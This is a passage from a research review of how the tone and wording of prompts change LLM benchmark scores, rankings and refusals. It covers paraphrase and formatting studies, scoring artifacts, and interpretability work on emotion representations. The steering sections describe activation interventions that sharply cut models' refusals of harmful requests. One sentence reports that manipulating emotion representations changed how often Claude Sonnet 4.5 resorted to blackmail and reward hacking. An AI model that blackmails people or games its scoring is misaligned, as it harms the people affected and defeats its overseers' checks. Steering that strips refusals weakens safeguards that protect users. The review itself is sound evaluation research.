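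Discarding failed rewrites could make the test easier, because hard questions may fail more often. Truong and colleagues corrected for this by sorting the original questions into ten levels of difficulty and restoring the original mix. They also ran a second entailment model, which disagreed with the first on about 15% of the rewrites. Including the disputed rewrites usually lowered the scores, which they take as a sign that their estimates are cautious. But scores would also fall if the disputed rewrites had lost the answer, and some of the accepted ones may have lost it too.

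Xia used the strictest check, a list of facts drawn up for each case before any rewriting. The list covered the start of the illness, its trigger, the main and accompanying symptoms, and the symptoms the patient did not have. Any version that did not match the list was redone until it did. This protects the listed facts, but the very polite version could still add hedges that made the patient sound less certain of them.

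Human raters can judge meaning directly, but researchers usually show them only a small sample. In Cao and colleagues' study, two people checked 250 rewrites, including 150 from Natural Questions, or about 30 of each kind. If a rewrite has lost its meaning, the worst it can do is turn a right answer into a wrong one. So if 5% of rewrites are faulty, and they are spread evenly over easy and hard questions, they can cost a model at most about 5% of its right answers. For Natural Questions, the comparison looks like this:

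| Rewrite | Failed the human check | Loss in final answers |
|---|---|---|
| More polite | 0% | 4.7% |
| Less formal | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| Typos | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Less readable | 0% | 15.2% |
| Translated and back | 3.3% | 26.6% |

Faulty rewrites could account for the entire loss from typos and almost all of the loss from informality, but not all of the loss from translation. More than a third of the translation loss would remain even if the true failure rate were 17%, the top of the 95% confidence interval for one failure in 30. However, the raters accepted changes of up to two letters in a name, and one published translation turns the ship HMS Blankney into "HMS Blankey". An error like that can easily make a search fail, regardless of the request's style.

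Faulty rewrites matter most when the effect of style is small. If a model answers 80% of the original questions correctly and 3% of the rewrites are faulty, its score could fall by 2.4 points even if style has no effect. Ordinary courtesy or mild rudeness usually changes the score by about that much in the prefix experiments. Comparisons between groups have the same problem, because some voices are harder to imitate without losing detail. If 2% of the rewrites are faulty in an educated voice and 7% in an uneducated one, the same model could appear to serve the second group four points worse.

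Researchers should publish a failure rate for each style, from a sample large enough to be informative. Thirty rewrites without a failure rule out only rates above about 10%. Ruling out rates above 3% takes about a hundred rewrites without a failure.

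## Benchmarks rerun under many wordings

Rewriting a message in a nervous patient's voice changes its vocabulary, sentence structure, punctuation and spelling all at once. Other researchers vary these features separately, usually without focusing on tone. They rerun whole benchmarks with different separators, synonyms or typing errors, and record how much each score changes and whether the models' ranking changes. Their results help readers judge whether an effect of tone is large or small compared with the effects of other prompt changes.

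### Formats and separators

The largest figure comes from early work by Sclar and colleagues (2024), who varied details such as capital letters, spaces and separators and found differences in accuracy of up to 76 points on one model. That is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a typical change. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found that paraphrasing the instructions in a prompt could change the ranking of models.

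*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* found large differences on newer models. Benchmark prompts often contain a few solved examples before the real question, and something has to separate them. The researchers tried 30 separators, including the comma, the question mark and the line break, and kept everything else the same. These are the results in per cent on MMLU, with the spread on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, for comparison:

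| Model | MMLU, best separator | MMLU, worst separator | MMLU spread | ARC-Challenge spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2 | 30.8 | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0 | 41.5 | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2 | 64.2 | 16.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 33.0 | 45.6 | not given |

A spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores. GPT-4o scored 33.0% when a question mark separated the examples, but it averaged 70.6% with the other 29 characters. A tester who picked a separator at random would probably miss the low score.

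The models also seem to have had trouble identifying where one example ended and the next began. When the researchers added a line naming the separator, average scores rose by 1.5 to 27.9 points. Few users write prompts that include a series of solved examples, so changes to the wording of the question itself are more relevant to tone.

### Paraphrases, synonyms and typing errors

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. They gave the originals and the paraphrases to 34 models. On average, a model chose the same option across all six versions for 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, for example, the original score was above the usual range of paraphrased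 scores for 28 models, inside it for five and below it for one.

If rewording affected scores only at random, about as many models should have gained as lost. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that the original questions were in the models' training data, which would inflate scores on the published wording. Faulty paraphrases are another possible explanation, because no human had checked them. GPT-4o mini was also told to avoid negations, which probably made questions such as "Which of these is not a mammal?" hard to paraphrase.

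The order of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they agree on none, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. However, the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and a paraphrase is unlikely to close a gap that large. The bottom six had practically identical scores on every benchmark, as if they always chose the same option, which would make their answers perfectly consistent across paraphrases without showing any knowledge.

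Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested the effects of word choice and sentence structure separately. A language model rewrote each benchmark in two ways, once replacing words with synonyms and once keeping the words but changing the grammar, for instance from active to passive. Across 23 models, the synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, and the grammatical changes lowered it by 1.6.

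Lost content probably accounts for some of the 7.7 points. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses an idea of the psychologist Abraham Maslow. In the synonym version, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong one from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The originals are names of theories, so a student who had learned them might well hesitate over the new versions. Kostić and colleagues had told the model to preserve technical terms, but it evidently didn't always.

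They also conclude that larger models are less robust on MMLU, because larger models lost more points. But a small model that mostly guesses has few points to lose. Guessing earns about 25% on MMLU, so it is fairer to compare how much of its score above 25% each model lost. By that measure, GPT-OSS-120b was slightly more robust than the two smaller models. It lost 16% (9.7 of 61.1 points), while Llama 3.1 8B lost 21% (8.1 of 37.8) and Gemma 3 1B lost 20% (2.7 of 13.8).

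Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, compared several kinds of change on the same benchmarks. For each kind, they recorded the largest drop that any change of that kind caused, and averaged it over six multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the drops in percentage points for four of their eight models:

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
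|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, split or merged words and the like | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or new lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to tone, since people express it by adding phrases or choosing different words. For most of the eight models, these changes lower scores less than typing errors do. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points, but no other model's by more than 1.2. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more. Romanou and colleagues warn that a language model's paraphrases may be easier than human ones because they make the language more standard.

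*Brittlebench* also estimates how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers comes from changes to the prompt. The share is roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they treat these shares as upper limits. A model that guessed at random each time would get a share close to 100%, even though the wording had no effect.

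Rewording had much less effect on a questionnaire. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) paraphrased all 18 items of a survey of general beliefs and gave them to eight models ten times each. The average scores on the survey's scales barely changed, and the original and paraphrased versions correlated at 0.99. A survey scale averages several graded answers, so a slight shift in one of them matters less than on a test item marked right or wrong.

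### When scoring misses a correct answer

The official answer to the arithmetic question about how many dollars Jake started with is "30". Suppose one template ends with "Reply with the number only" and a model writes "30". Another template asks for the answer in a sentence, and the model writes "Jake started with thirty dollars." A program that searches for "30" marks the second response wrong, though it is correct. If a model solves 90% of such problems with either template, but spells out the number in half of its correct answers to the second, it scores 90% with the first template and 45% with the second.

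Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity is of this kind. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates and scored the results twice, once with rigid rules and once with a judge model. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the rigid method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options and counted the most likely one as its choice, instead of scoring a written response. Those probabilities can be misleading if the model was about to begin with something else, such as "The answer is".

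On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates with rigid scoring. With the judge, it averaged 90% and typically varied by half a point. The templates also ranked four open models more consistently with the judge. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated, averaged about 0.3 across pairs of templates with rigid scoring and 0.92 with the judge.

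A judge model isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rigid program could recognise equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50 with a judge model, so the scoring method was not the only cause of the low correlation.

Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under all 12 templates. The model answered 27% of the questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 48%. Because people did the grading, errors by a scoring program can't explain these changes. The averages stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others, as in the experiments with "Please" and "I order you".

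Whether a badly formatted answer should count as wrong depends on what the test is meant to measure. In a test of arithmetic it shouldn't, because "thirty dollars" is correct. But if a company's software reads the model's output and can't parse numbers written as words, a prompt wording that makes the model write "thirty" will cause real failures, and a judge that ignores formatting would miss them.

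Scoring may also explain why laboratories get such different results for the same model. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44% on ARC-Challenge in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, 66% in Lunardi and colleagues' study, and 83% with the judge in Hua and colleagues' study. The question sets differ slightly, and the first study's prompts included solved examples. Still, the gap of almost 40 points between procedures is far larger than the 5.8-point gap between the best and worst of the 30 separators.

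### Is it the wording or just another attempt?

A model's answers can also vary by chance. To separate this from the effect of wording, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, gave four models seven wordings of each question from three benchmarks and ran every wording five times. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to a question differed in correctness more often when the wordings were different than when the wording was the same. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Qwen 3 8B's answers differed in correctness in 6.6% of comparisons between repeats of the same wording and 17.2% of comparisons between wordings. In the one exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so it had very few right answers that a different wording could turn wrong.

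This study is the best evidence that sensitivity to wording is more than noise or bad scoring. The researchers scored each benchmark with a suitable method, using several judge models for open answers. They varied the structure and style of the prompts, including polite, casual, formal, confident and supportive versions. Two models checked that each version meant the same as the original, and people agreed with the result for about 97% of the pairs they examined. The main results pool all the styles, so they don't isolate the effect of politeness.

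Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, combined repeats with variants on much newer models. Their test has 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that give off no steam. They ran each question six times on 18 models and calculated the chance of passing increasingly strict tests. The five best models averaged as follows:

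| What the model has to get right | Average of the five best models |
|---|---|
| One attempt at one question | 96.9% |
| Four attempts at one question | 95.5% |
| Four attempts at each of the four questions in a family | 85.8% |

Repetition accounts for little more than one point of the eleven-point gap. The other ten or so come from requiring the model to pass all four questions in a family instead of one. If results on the four questions were independent, a model that passes each with probability 0.955 would pass all four 83% of the time (0.955⁴). The actual rate of 85.8% is barely higher, so success on one question in a family is only a weak sign that the model will succeed on the next.

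The gap can't be attributed to wording alone, because the four questions can also differ in their names, layout, picture and even correct answer. More than half of the questions include an image, and visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused few errors. A picture with one mostly hidden object could produce that pattern without any effect of wording. Wording therefore explains at most about ten points of the gap and probably much less. The questions are also unusually likely to cause errors, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model in a trial panel had answered wrongly.

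*Knowledge without Wisdom* studied a very different task and found that the prompt matters little compared with other sources of error. It compared 16 models' ratings of transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons with how much the pupils went on to learn. The choice of model and prompting strategy together reliably explained only 15% of the error. Most of the error was common to all the models, so a better prompt could not have removed much of it.

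That result doesn't apply to the ranking of models, because errors that all models share cancel out in comparisons. In the invented reliability example, the interaction between model and wording made up only about 0.25% of the variance that affects comparisons, yet it kept the reliability of a test with one wording below 0.7.

### Right once or right every time

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report the largest differences of any recent study. They gave eight open models 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. A judge model scored the answers and accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as equivalent, so the Jake problem can't explain the results. On average, the share of problems a model solved in at least one wording was 74.7 points higher than the share it solved in every wording. Phi-4, for example, solved 93.4% of the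 school mathematics problems in their original wording, 99.2% in at least one wording and 38.2% in every wording.

The 38.2% is a worst-case score that no single set of prompts would produce. A model that answered each of 20 wordings correctly 95% of the time, independently, would get all 20 right for only 36% of the problems. The worst-case score also keeps falling as a tester adds wordings. Thakur and colleagues found that answers to 67% of problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse in at least one rewording, but a single rewording would have revealed only 30% of those problems.

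The effect varied by type of rewording. Across all models and benchmarks, adding extra spaces turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, while splitting a problem into a series of small questions turned 48.9% into wrong ones. Some of these changes would have happened without any rewording. Faghih and colleagues found that even at the setting meant to remove chance, repeated runs of the same wording produced different results in up to 4.9% of cases. The rewordings also turned some wrong answers into right ones.

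No human checked the rewordings, and one of the published examples may be faulty. The problem gives the thickness of the first two books on a shelf, describes the other two in relation to them, and asks for the total thickness. Phi-4 found the total when the problem began "Would you be so kind as to calculate", but when the rewording split it into small questions, it replied that it didn't have enough information. The printed excerpt of that version contains only questions, so Phi-4's reply was correct if the full version also left out the measurements.

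Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models depend most on the wording of the test, because they lose more from rewording than they gain. The imbalance is largely arithmetic, since a model that already solves 93% of the problems can gain at most 7 points but can lose up to 93.

Faghih and colleagues measure the same behaviour more usefully by calculating the share of wordings in which the model answers each question correctly, then looking at how these shares are distributed. On MMLU, the typical model got 37% of the questions right under some wordings and wrong under others. The figure was 55% on TruthfulQA and between 20% and 24% on two mathematics benchmarks and a test of using software tools.

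Two models with the same average can differ a lot in this respect. Suppose model A gets half of the questions right in every wording and the other half wrong in every wording, while model B gets every question right in half of its wordings. Both average 50%. If a user tries two wordings chosen at random, the results are:

| | At least one right | Both right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 100% |
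| Model B | 75% | 25% | 100% |

The chance of succeeding at least once plus the chance of succeeding both times is always twice the average. So when two models have the same average, the one more likely to succeed at least once must be less likely to succeed both times. B is the better choice for a programmer who can test each answer and try again, while A is better for a clinic where two patients may ask the same question in different words and both need the right answer.

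Real models differ in the same way. Averaged over wordings, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B scored within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU. With five wordings, Llama 3 was ten points more likely to answer a question correctly in all five and nine points less likely to answer it correctly in at least one. A model's ordinary score can also rise while the model becomes less dependable. Switching on Qwen 3 8B's reasoning raised its MMLU accuracy by 6.2 points but lowered the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording by 4.4 points.

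### Why the studies disagree about rankings

Lunardi and colleagues report that rankings mostly survive paraphrasing, while Romanou and colleagues report that a single change to the prompt reorders their six open models in 63% of cases. Part of this disagreement comes from how changes are counted. Lunardi and colleagues' 34 models form 561 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 means that about 28 pairs are in a different order. Six models form only 15 pairs, and *Brittlebench* counts the ranking as changed even if just two neighbouring models swap places. That swap gives a tau of 0.87, which Kostić and colleagues would class as moderate agreement.

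The closeness of the models matters most. Suppose a change of wording typically shifts the difference between two models by 2 points, in a bell-shaped pattern. The chance that it reverses their order is then:

| True lead | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 31% |
| 3 points | 7% |
| 5 points | 0.6% |
| 10 points | practically none |

A correlation over a long list of models mostly reflects pairs that are far apart, so it can be high even if the order of closely matched models is random. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers in Wikipedia passages, Kostić and colleagues saw GPT-4.1 Nano drop from eighth to twelfth when synonyms replaced some of the words. But the models in eighth to twelfth place had originally scored between 93.7 and 94.1 on similarity to the correct answer, and a spread of 0.4 points is hardly enough to rank them under any wording.

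Faghih and colleagues found both patterns in one set of data. Across all their models, rankings by the original wording agreed closely with rankings by the average over wordings, with a tau between 0.90 and 0.99. But among 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points of each other, about half switched order depending on whether a model had to succeed on at least one of five wordings or on all five.

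Wording can change scores a lot without changing the ranking much. Synonyms lowered the score of every model that had scored above 60% on MMLU by between 7.6 and 10.2 points, but the tau between the two rankings was still 0.98. The test became harder for all the models, so most of the effect cancelled out in comparisons. In *Brittlebench*, quotation marks and new lines around the prompt lowered some models' scores far more than others', and the rank correlation with the original order was between 0.63 and 0.73. With six models, a correlation of 0.66 results when one model falls three places and the rest keep their order. For split words and extra spaces around punctuation, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.96.

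Scoring can itself create an interaction between model and template, because models phrase their answers differently. If one model always writes "30" and another sometimes writes "thirty dollars", a rigid scoring program gives the first an advantage that varies by template. This is probably why the rank correlation on ARC-Challenge rose so much when Hua and colleagues changed the scoring.

Tone seems to be one of the milder changes in wording. Polite, casual and formal versions of a question are paraphrases, and most paraphrases that keep the content move average scores by a few points at most, much like ordinary courtesy in the prefix experiments. A shift that small can easily reorder models one point apart, but not models ten points apart. The wider studies combine tone with other changes, so they don't show how often tone alone reorders models. Faghih and colleagues have published all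 their models' answers, so if the files record the style of each wording, anyone could rank the models separately on the polite and casual versions.

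## Evidence from inside models on why tone has an effect

Rerunning a benchmark in many wordings shows how far the scores move, but not why. Researchers have proposed four causes, which could all operate at once:

| Proposed cause | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Register of the training text | Some registers usually come with better answers than others, and the model imitates this | Register affects answers even in a model without chat training |
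| Unfamiliar wording | A model handles phrases better if it has often met similar ones | Odd wording lowers scores whether it is polite or rude |
| Training on human preferences | People rewarded replies that suited the user's mood | Tone brings out apology, agreement or caution, mainly in chat models |
| Amount of reasoning | Some tones make the model reason for longer | Accuracy rises and falls with the amount of reasoning |

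### The register of the training text

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in existing text. If carefully written questions on the web usually get careful answers, and questions like "anyone know this??" usually get guesses, a model that predicts well might answer the second kind with a guess even when it could have answered properly.

*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson et al., 2025) tested whether a model learns different things from different registers. The researchers sorted web pages by register and trained a separate small model on each register, using up to 100 billion tokens. The model trained on how-to instructions beat almost all the others on practical questions about physical objects, but was among the worst on MMLU. The one trained on narratives did well on questions about social situations but barely beat guessing on hard science questions. Opinion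 pieces produced the fourth-best model overall and news articles one of the worst, so the ranking didn't simply follow formality.

These results concern the register of the training text, not of the prompt. The explanation holds only if a model trained on every register also imitates better or worse answers depending on the prompt's register. Researchers could test this by asking such a model the same questions in the style of a forum and of a textbook, before any chat training.

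The nearest existing evidence is Yin and colleagues' finding that the rudest prompt hurt the performance of Llama 2's chat model far more than that of its base model. Both models learned from the same pretraining text, so that text alone can't explain the chat model's sharp drop, though it might explain smaller effects.

### Unfamiliar wording

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

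perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to that token after reading the ones before it. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens.

In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed that prompts work better when they have lower perplexity, meaning they are more familiar to the model. They wrote or generated roughly a hundred or more prompts for each of several tasks and tested them on the OPT and Bloom model families. On one news-sorting task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77 for the largest OPT model, so more familiar prompts strongly tended to be more accurate. Most of the other correlations were also negative,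 but for the same model they were +0.14 on film reviews and +0.18 on offensive tweets.

A third factor can produce such correlations between perplexity and performance. In the translation task, prompts with quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and also gave better results, perhaps because the marks showed the model where its answer should go. Among those prompts alone, the correlations for OPT were weaker, between −0.28 and −0.38, compared with −0.44 to −0.48 across all prompts.

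Gonen and colleagues didn't vary tone, and a rude prompt isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one. Insults are common online, so "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" may well have a higher perplexity than "answer this, idiot". An experimenter with an open model could calculate the perplexity of every prefix and check whether tone still matters among prefixes with similar perplexity.

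Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, came closer to separating the two. They added a single word to the end of 900 questions. It was either polite ("kindly"), random ("banana") or insulting, at three levels of toxicity. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model | No added word | Polite | Random | Highly toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
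| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 59.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.9 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 26.0 | 24.8 | 19.5 | 22.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.4 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 |

Random words lowered performance more than the strongest insults in six of the seven models. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from having a stray word in the prompt, whatever its tone. Refusals stayed below 2.2%, so they can't explain the drops. Unfamiliarity is one possible reason, but a model might also mistake a word like "banana" for part of the question. These effects appeared when the models had to answer with a single token. When they could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

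Shimgekar and colleagues also looked inside three small open models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers used a tool that breaks activations down into features and estimates how much each feature contributes to the answer. Each feature tends to respond to a particular kind of content. The most active features matched the added word, so they differed between "please", "banana" and swearing.

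They then compared the features whose activity varied least across the types of added words with those whose activity varied most. On easy science questions, activity in the most variable group rose by 108% with polite words, 155% with random words and 163% with highly toxic ones, while activity in the stable group fell. They suggest that the added words divert computation from stable reasoning. But they had picked the variable features for their sensitivity to added words, so the large change is partly a result of the selection. They also didn't suppress those features to see whether accuracy recovered, and they warn against treating such results as definitive causal explanations.

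### Finding and steering a direction

Experiments that do intervene usually use a direction, which is a fixed pattern of change across all the numbers in a layer's activations. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, which average (1, 2) for requests the model answers and (3, 1) for requests it refuses. Subtracting the first average from the second gives (2, −1), a direction that points towards refusal.

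A researcher measures how far a request lies along this direction by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. The average answered request scores 2×1 − 1×2 = 0, and the average refused one scores 2×3 − 1×1 = 5. A request with activations of (2, 1) scores 3. If an opening sentence that sounds upset changes them to (2.5, 0.8), the score rises to 4.2, so the request has moved towards refusal. The arithmetic is the same for real layers, which produce thousands of numbers.

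Such a shift is only a correlation. To test whether the direction affects the model's behaviour, researchers add or subtract it while the model is running, which they call steering.

### Distress and refusal

In preference training, raters compare a model's replies, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind raters prefer. If raters like an apology after a complaint, or caution with someone who sounds upset, the model may learn to react to the user's mood as well as the question.

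In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put either a calm opening, such as "My thoughts are calm. I feel balanced.", or a distressed one, such as "My thoughts are racing. I feel deeply distressed.", before the same request. Asked to explain how to construct a fictional story that resembles a deception, Llama 3.1 8B gave detailed steps after the calm opening, but after the distressed one it refused and suggested seeing a mental health professional.

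The researchers found a refusal direction in each of two models, then used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to pick out the 32 features most closely aligned with it. Distress moved harmless requests towards refusal by 0.16 standard deviations in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen 3 8B, and hardly moved harmful ones. The selected features accounted for 30.2% of that average shift in Llama and 59.0% in Qwen. The researchers then reversed the features' part of the shift at its natural size. These are the refusal rates for 128 harmless requests, averaged over the three sets that they came from:

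| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Calm opening | 18.23% | 5.73% |
| Distressed opening | 21.35% | 22.92% |
| Distressed, shift reversed in the selected features | 20.83% | 18.75% |
| Distressed, shift reversed in random features | 21.35% | 21.35% |

Distress clearly raised Qwen's refusals from 8 to 27. Llama's rose only from 22 to 25, which could easily be chance. Yet the internal shifts in the two models were similar in size, so the size of the shift alone doesn't predict how much behaviour will change.

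The reversal gives some causal evidence for Qwen. It removed about a quarter of the extra refusals, more than the random features did, but the difference was only a few requests. In Llama, the improvement was equivalent to one request. The figures of 30.2% and 59.0% therefore measure a shift in activations, not the share of refusals that the features cause.

Miao and colleagues also amplified the reversal, to 20 times its natural size in Llama and 10 times in Qwen, which cut refusals of distressed requests to 7.29% in both models. But in Llama it also cut refusals after a calm opening from 18.23% to 4.17%, so it removed caution unrelated to distress. The researchers warn that these effects don't measure the fraction of refusals that the features causally mediate. Amplified steering shows that the features can control refusal, but not that distress normally affects refusal through them.

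Distress can keep a user from getting an answer even when the model doesn't refuse. When the researchers worked the distress into the request itself, instead of putting it in a separate opening, both models rarely refused outright. But Llama acknowledged the feelings without addressing the request in 34 of 124 cases, and Qwen did so in 36. A test that counted only refusals would miss these deflections. After the amplified reversal, 33 of Llama's deflections and 31 of Qwen's remained, so they seem to depend on something other than the refusal features.

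### Representations of emotion

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used labelled texts to calculate a direction in a model's activations for each of a wider set of 27 emotions. The directions formed a rough circle along two axes that psychologists use for human emotions, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited).

Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards higher arousal reduced its refusal rate on harmful requests from 86.5% to 59.5%, and steering it equally far towards calm raised the rate to 93.5%. The model's agreement with the user's stated political opinion rose from 78% to 84% with the same steering towards higher arousal and fell to 61% with steering towards calm. Steering in random directions had almost no effect. Mild steering changed accuracy on competition mathematics by no more than about one point, but it also changed refusals by only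 about four points.

Sun and colleagues think that steering works partly through individual words. Words that begin refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie towards the unpleasant, calm side of the two axes, and words such as "Here" and "Yes" towards the pleasant side. When the researchers froze the scores of 21 such words after the first word of each reply, the refusal rate fell from 86.5% to 26.0%. Freezing 21 random words had no effect. Steering may also work in other ways, because mild steering towards calm still raised refusals from 26.0% to 44.0% with the scores frozen. But the frozen scores came from the start of the steered reply, so they may already have included part of the effect.

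The wording of a prompt can shift these representations too. Sun and colleagues put negative emotional sentences in front of requests, and every one moved the activations towards unpleasantness and calm. The sentence that caused the largest shift raised refusals by 30%. The effect of an angry or distressed message on refusals is harder to predict, because anger and distress are both unpleasant but high in arousal, and in Llama unpleasantness tended to raise refusals while arousal lowered them.

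Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) examines a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Sun and colleagues, the model's emotion representations form a similar circle. Miao and colleagues report that manipulating such representations changed how often the model resorted to blackmail and to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Emotion representations can therefore affect behaviour that matters in a safety test. But direct manipulation may change them much more than a user's rude or anxious message would, so its effects can't be taken as the effects of tone.

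None of these experiments shows that preference training created the link between emotion and refusal. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that it did not create the emotion representations. Steering worked in all nine models tested, including versions without chat training. In Qwen 2.5, steering towards hostility raised the measured activity of that emotion by 549 in the base version and 563 in the chat version. Models can apparently learn these representations from ordinary text, though preference training may still determine how the representations affect replies. A direct test would measure how the same prompts affect activations and answers before and after preference training.

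### The amount of reasoning

Dobariya and Kumar suggest that a model works like a dispatcher, assigning each prompt to one of five modes of reasoning based on its tone. On their account, rudeness may trigger longer thinking, and flattery may trigger a tendency to agree. They also propose that threats divert effort to safety checks and that neutral prompts get a fast answer with little reasoning. They call the modes speculative and say they are hard to validate because the models are closed.

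Their evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% between tones. Response time is a rough measure because it also depends on the length of the visible answer and server load. They also point to the design of the Gemini models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. In the usual version of that design, however, every token uses the same number of parameters, so the routing affects which parameters process a token but not how long the model thinks about the question.

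The conjecture is also very flexible. It holds that threats gave Gemini 2.5 Flash its best score by prompting deeper reasoning and gave GPT-5-nano its worst score by triggering safety checks. Neutral prompts are supposed to lower scores by encouraging fast answers, yet both OpenAI models did best with them. Because the conjecture assigns each model a different reaction after the results were known, testing it requires a new prediction.

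Kumar and Dobariya's later measurements of response length offer little support for the idea that tone affects accuracy by changing how much a model reasons. GPT-4o wrote more with flattery than with threats but was about equally accurate with both, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote more with threats than with the neutral prefix but got fewer answers right. These measurements mostly cover visible text, and longer text isn't always better reasoning. A more informative experiment would hold the amount of hidden reasoning constant, which some providers let users limit, and check whether the differences between tones shrink.

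### What closed models hide

Of the four explanations, only the one based on preference training has support from interventions inside models. These interventions show that changing emotion-related activity changes refusals and agreement, which is just one step of the explanation. The evidence on familiar wording is correlational, the register study varied the training text but not the prompts, and the conjecture about reasoning is based on response times.

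Even the intervention results don't explain the largest accuracy losses in the recent prefix experiments. Those losses occurred in GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights aren't public, while the steering experiments on refusal used open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Some work on mechanisms uses far smaller models. Zarra and Chiheb (2025), whose work Mehta and colleagues describe, proposed that polite words shift a model's attention but tested this only on a 2019 model with 82 million parameters.

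People who can only prompt a closed model and read its replies can't measure or steer its activations. They usually can't calculate a prompt's perplexity or query the model as it was before chat training, either. The developer can do all of this, as Anthropic's work on Claude shows. Everyone else would have to find an open model whose accuracy drops sharply with rude prompts, reverse the resulting shift in its activations by the same amount, and see whether it then correctly answers the questions that rudeness had made it miss.

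## Tone and wording in safety evaluations

Most of the experiments so far had an answer key. Jake started with 30 dollars, so if a rude prompt makes a model say 25, the model is wrong. Many safety tests have no such key, because they measure a tendency, such as how often a model refuses requests, takes harmful actions or changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* draws the distinction this way: capability tests ask what a model can do, while alignment tests have to determine whether it actually will misbehave when it gets the chance. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government.)

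A correct answer in one wording is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a refusal in one wording is much weaker evidence of a general tendency to refuse, because the model might have complied with another version of the same request. If two versions give different refusal rates, the tester has no answer key for deciding which rate is right, since each rate measures the model's tendency to refuse in that wording.

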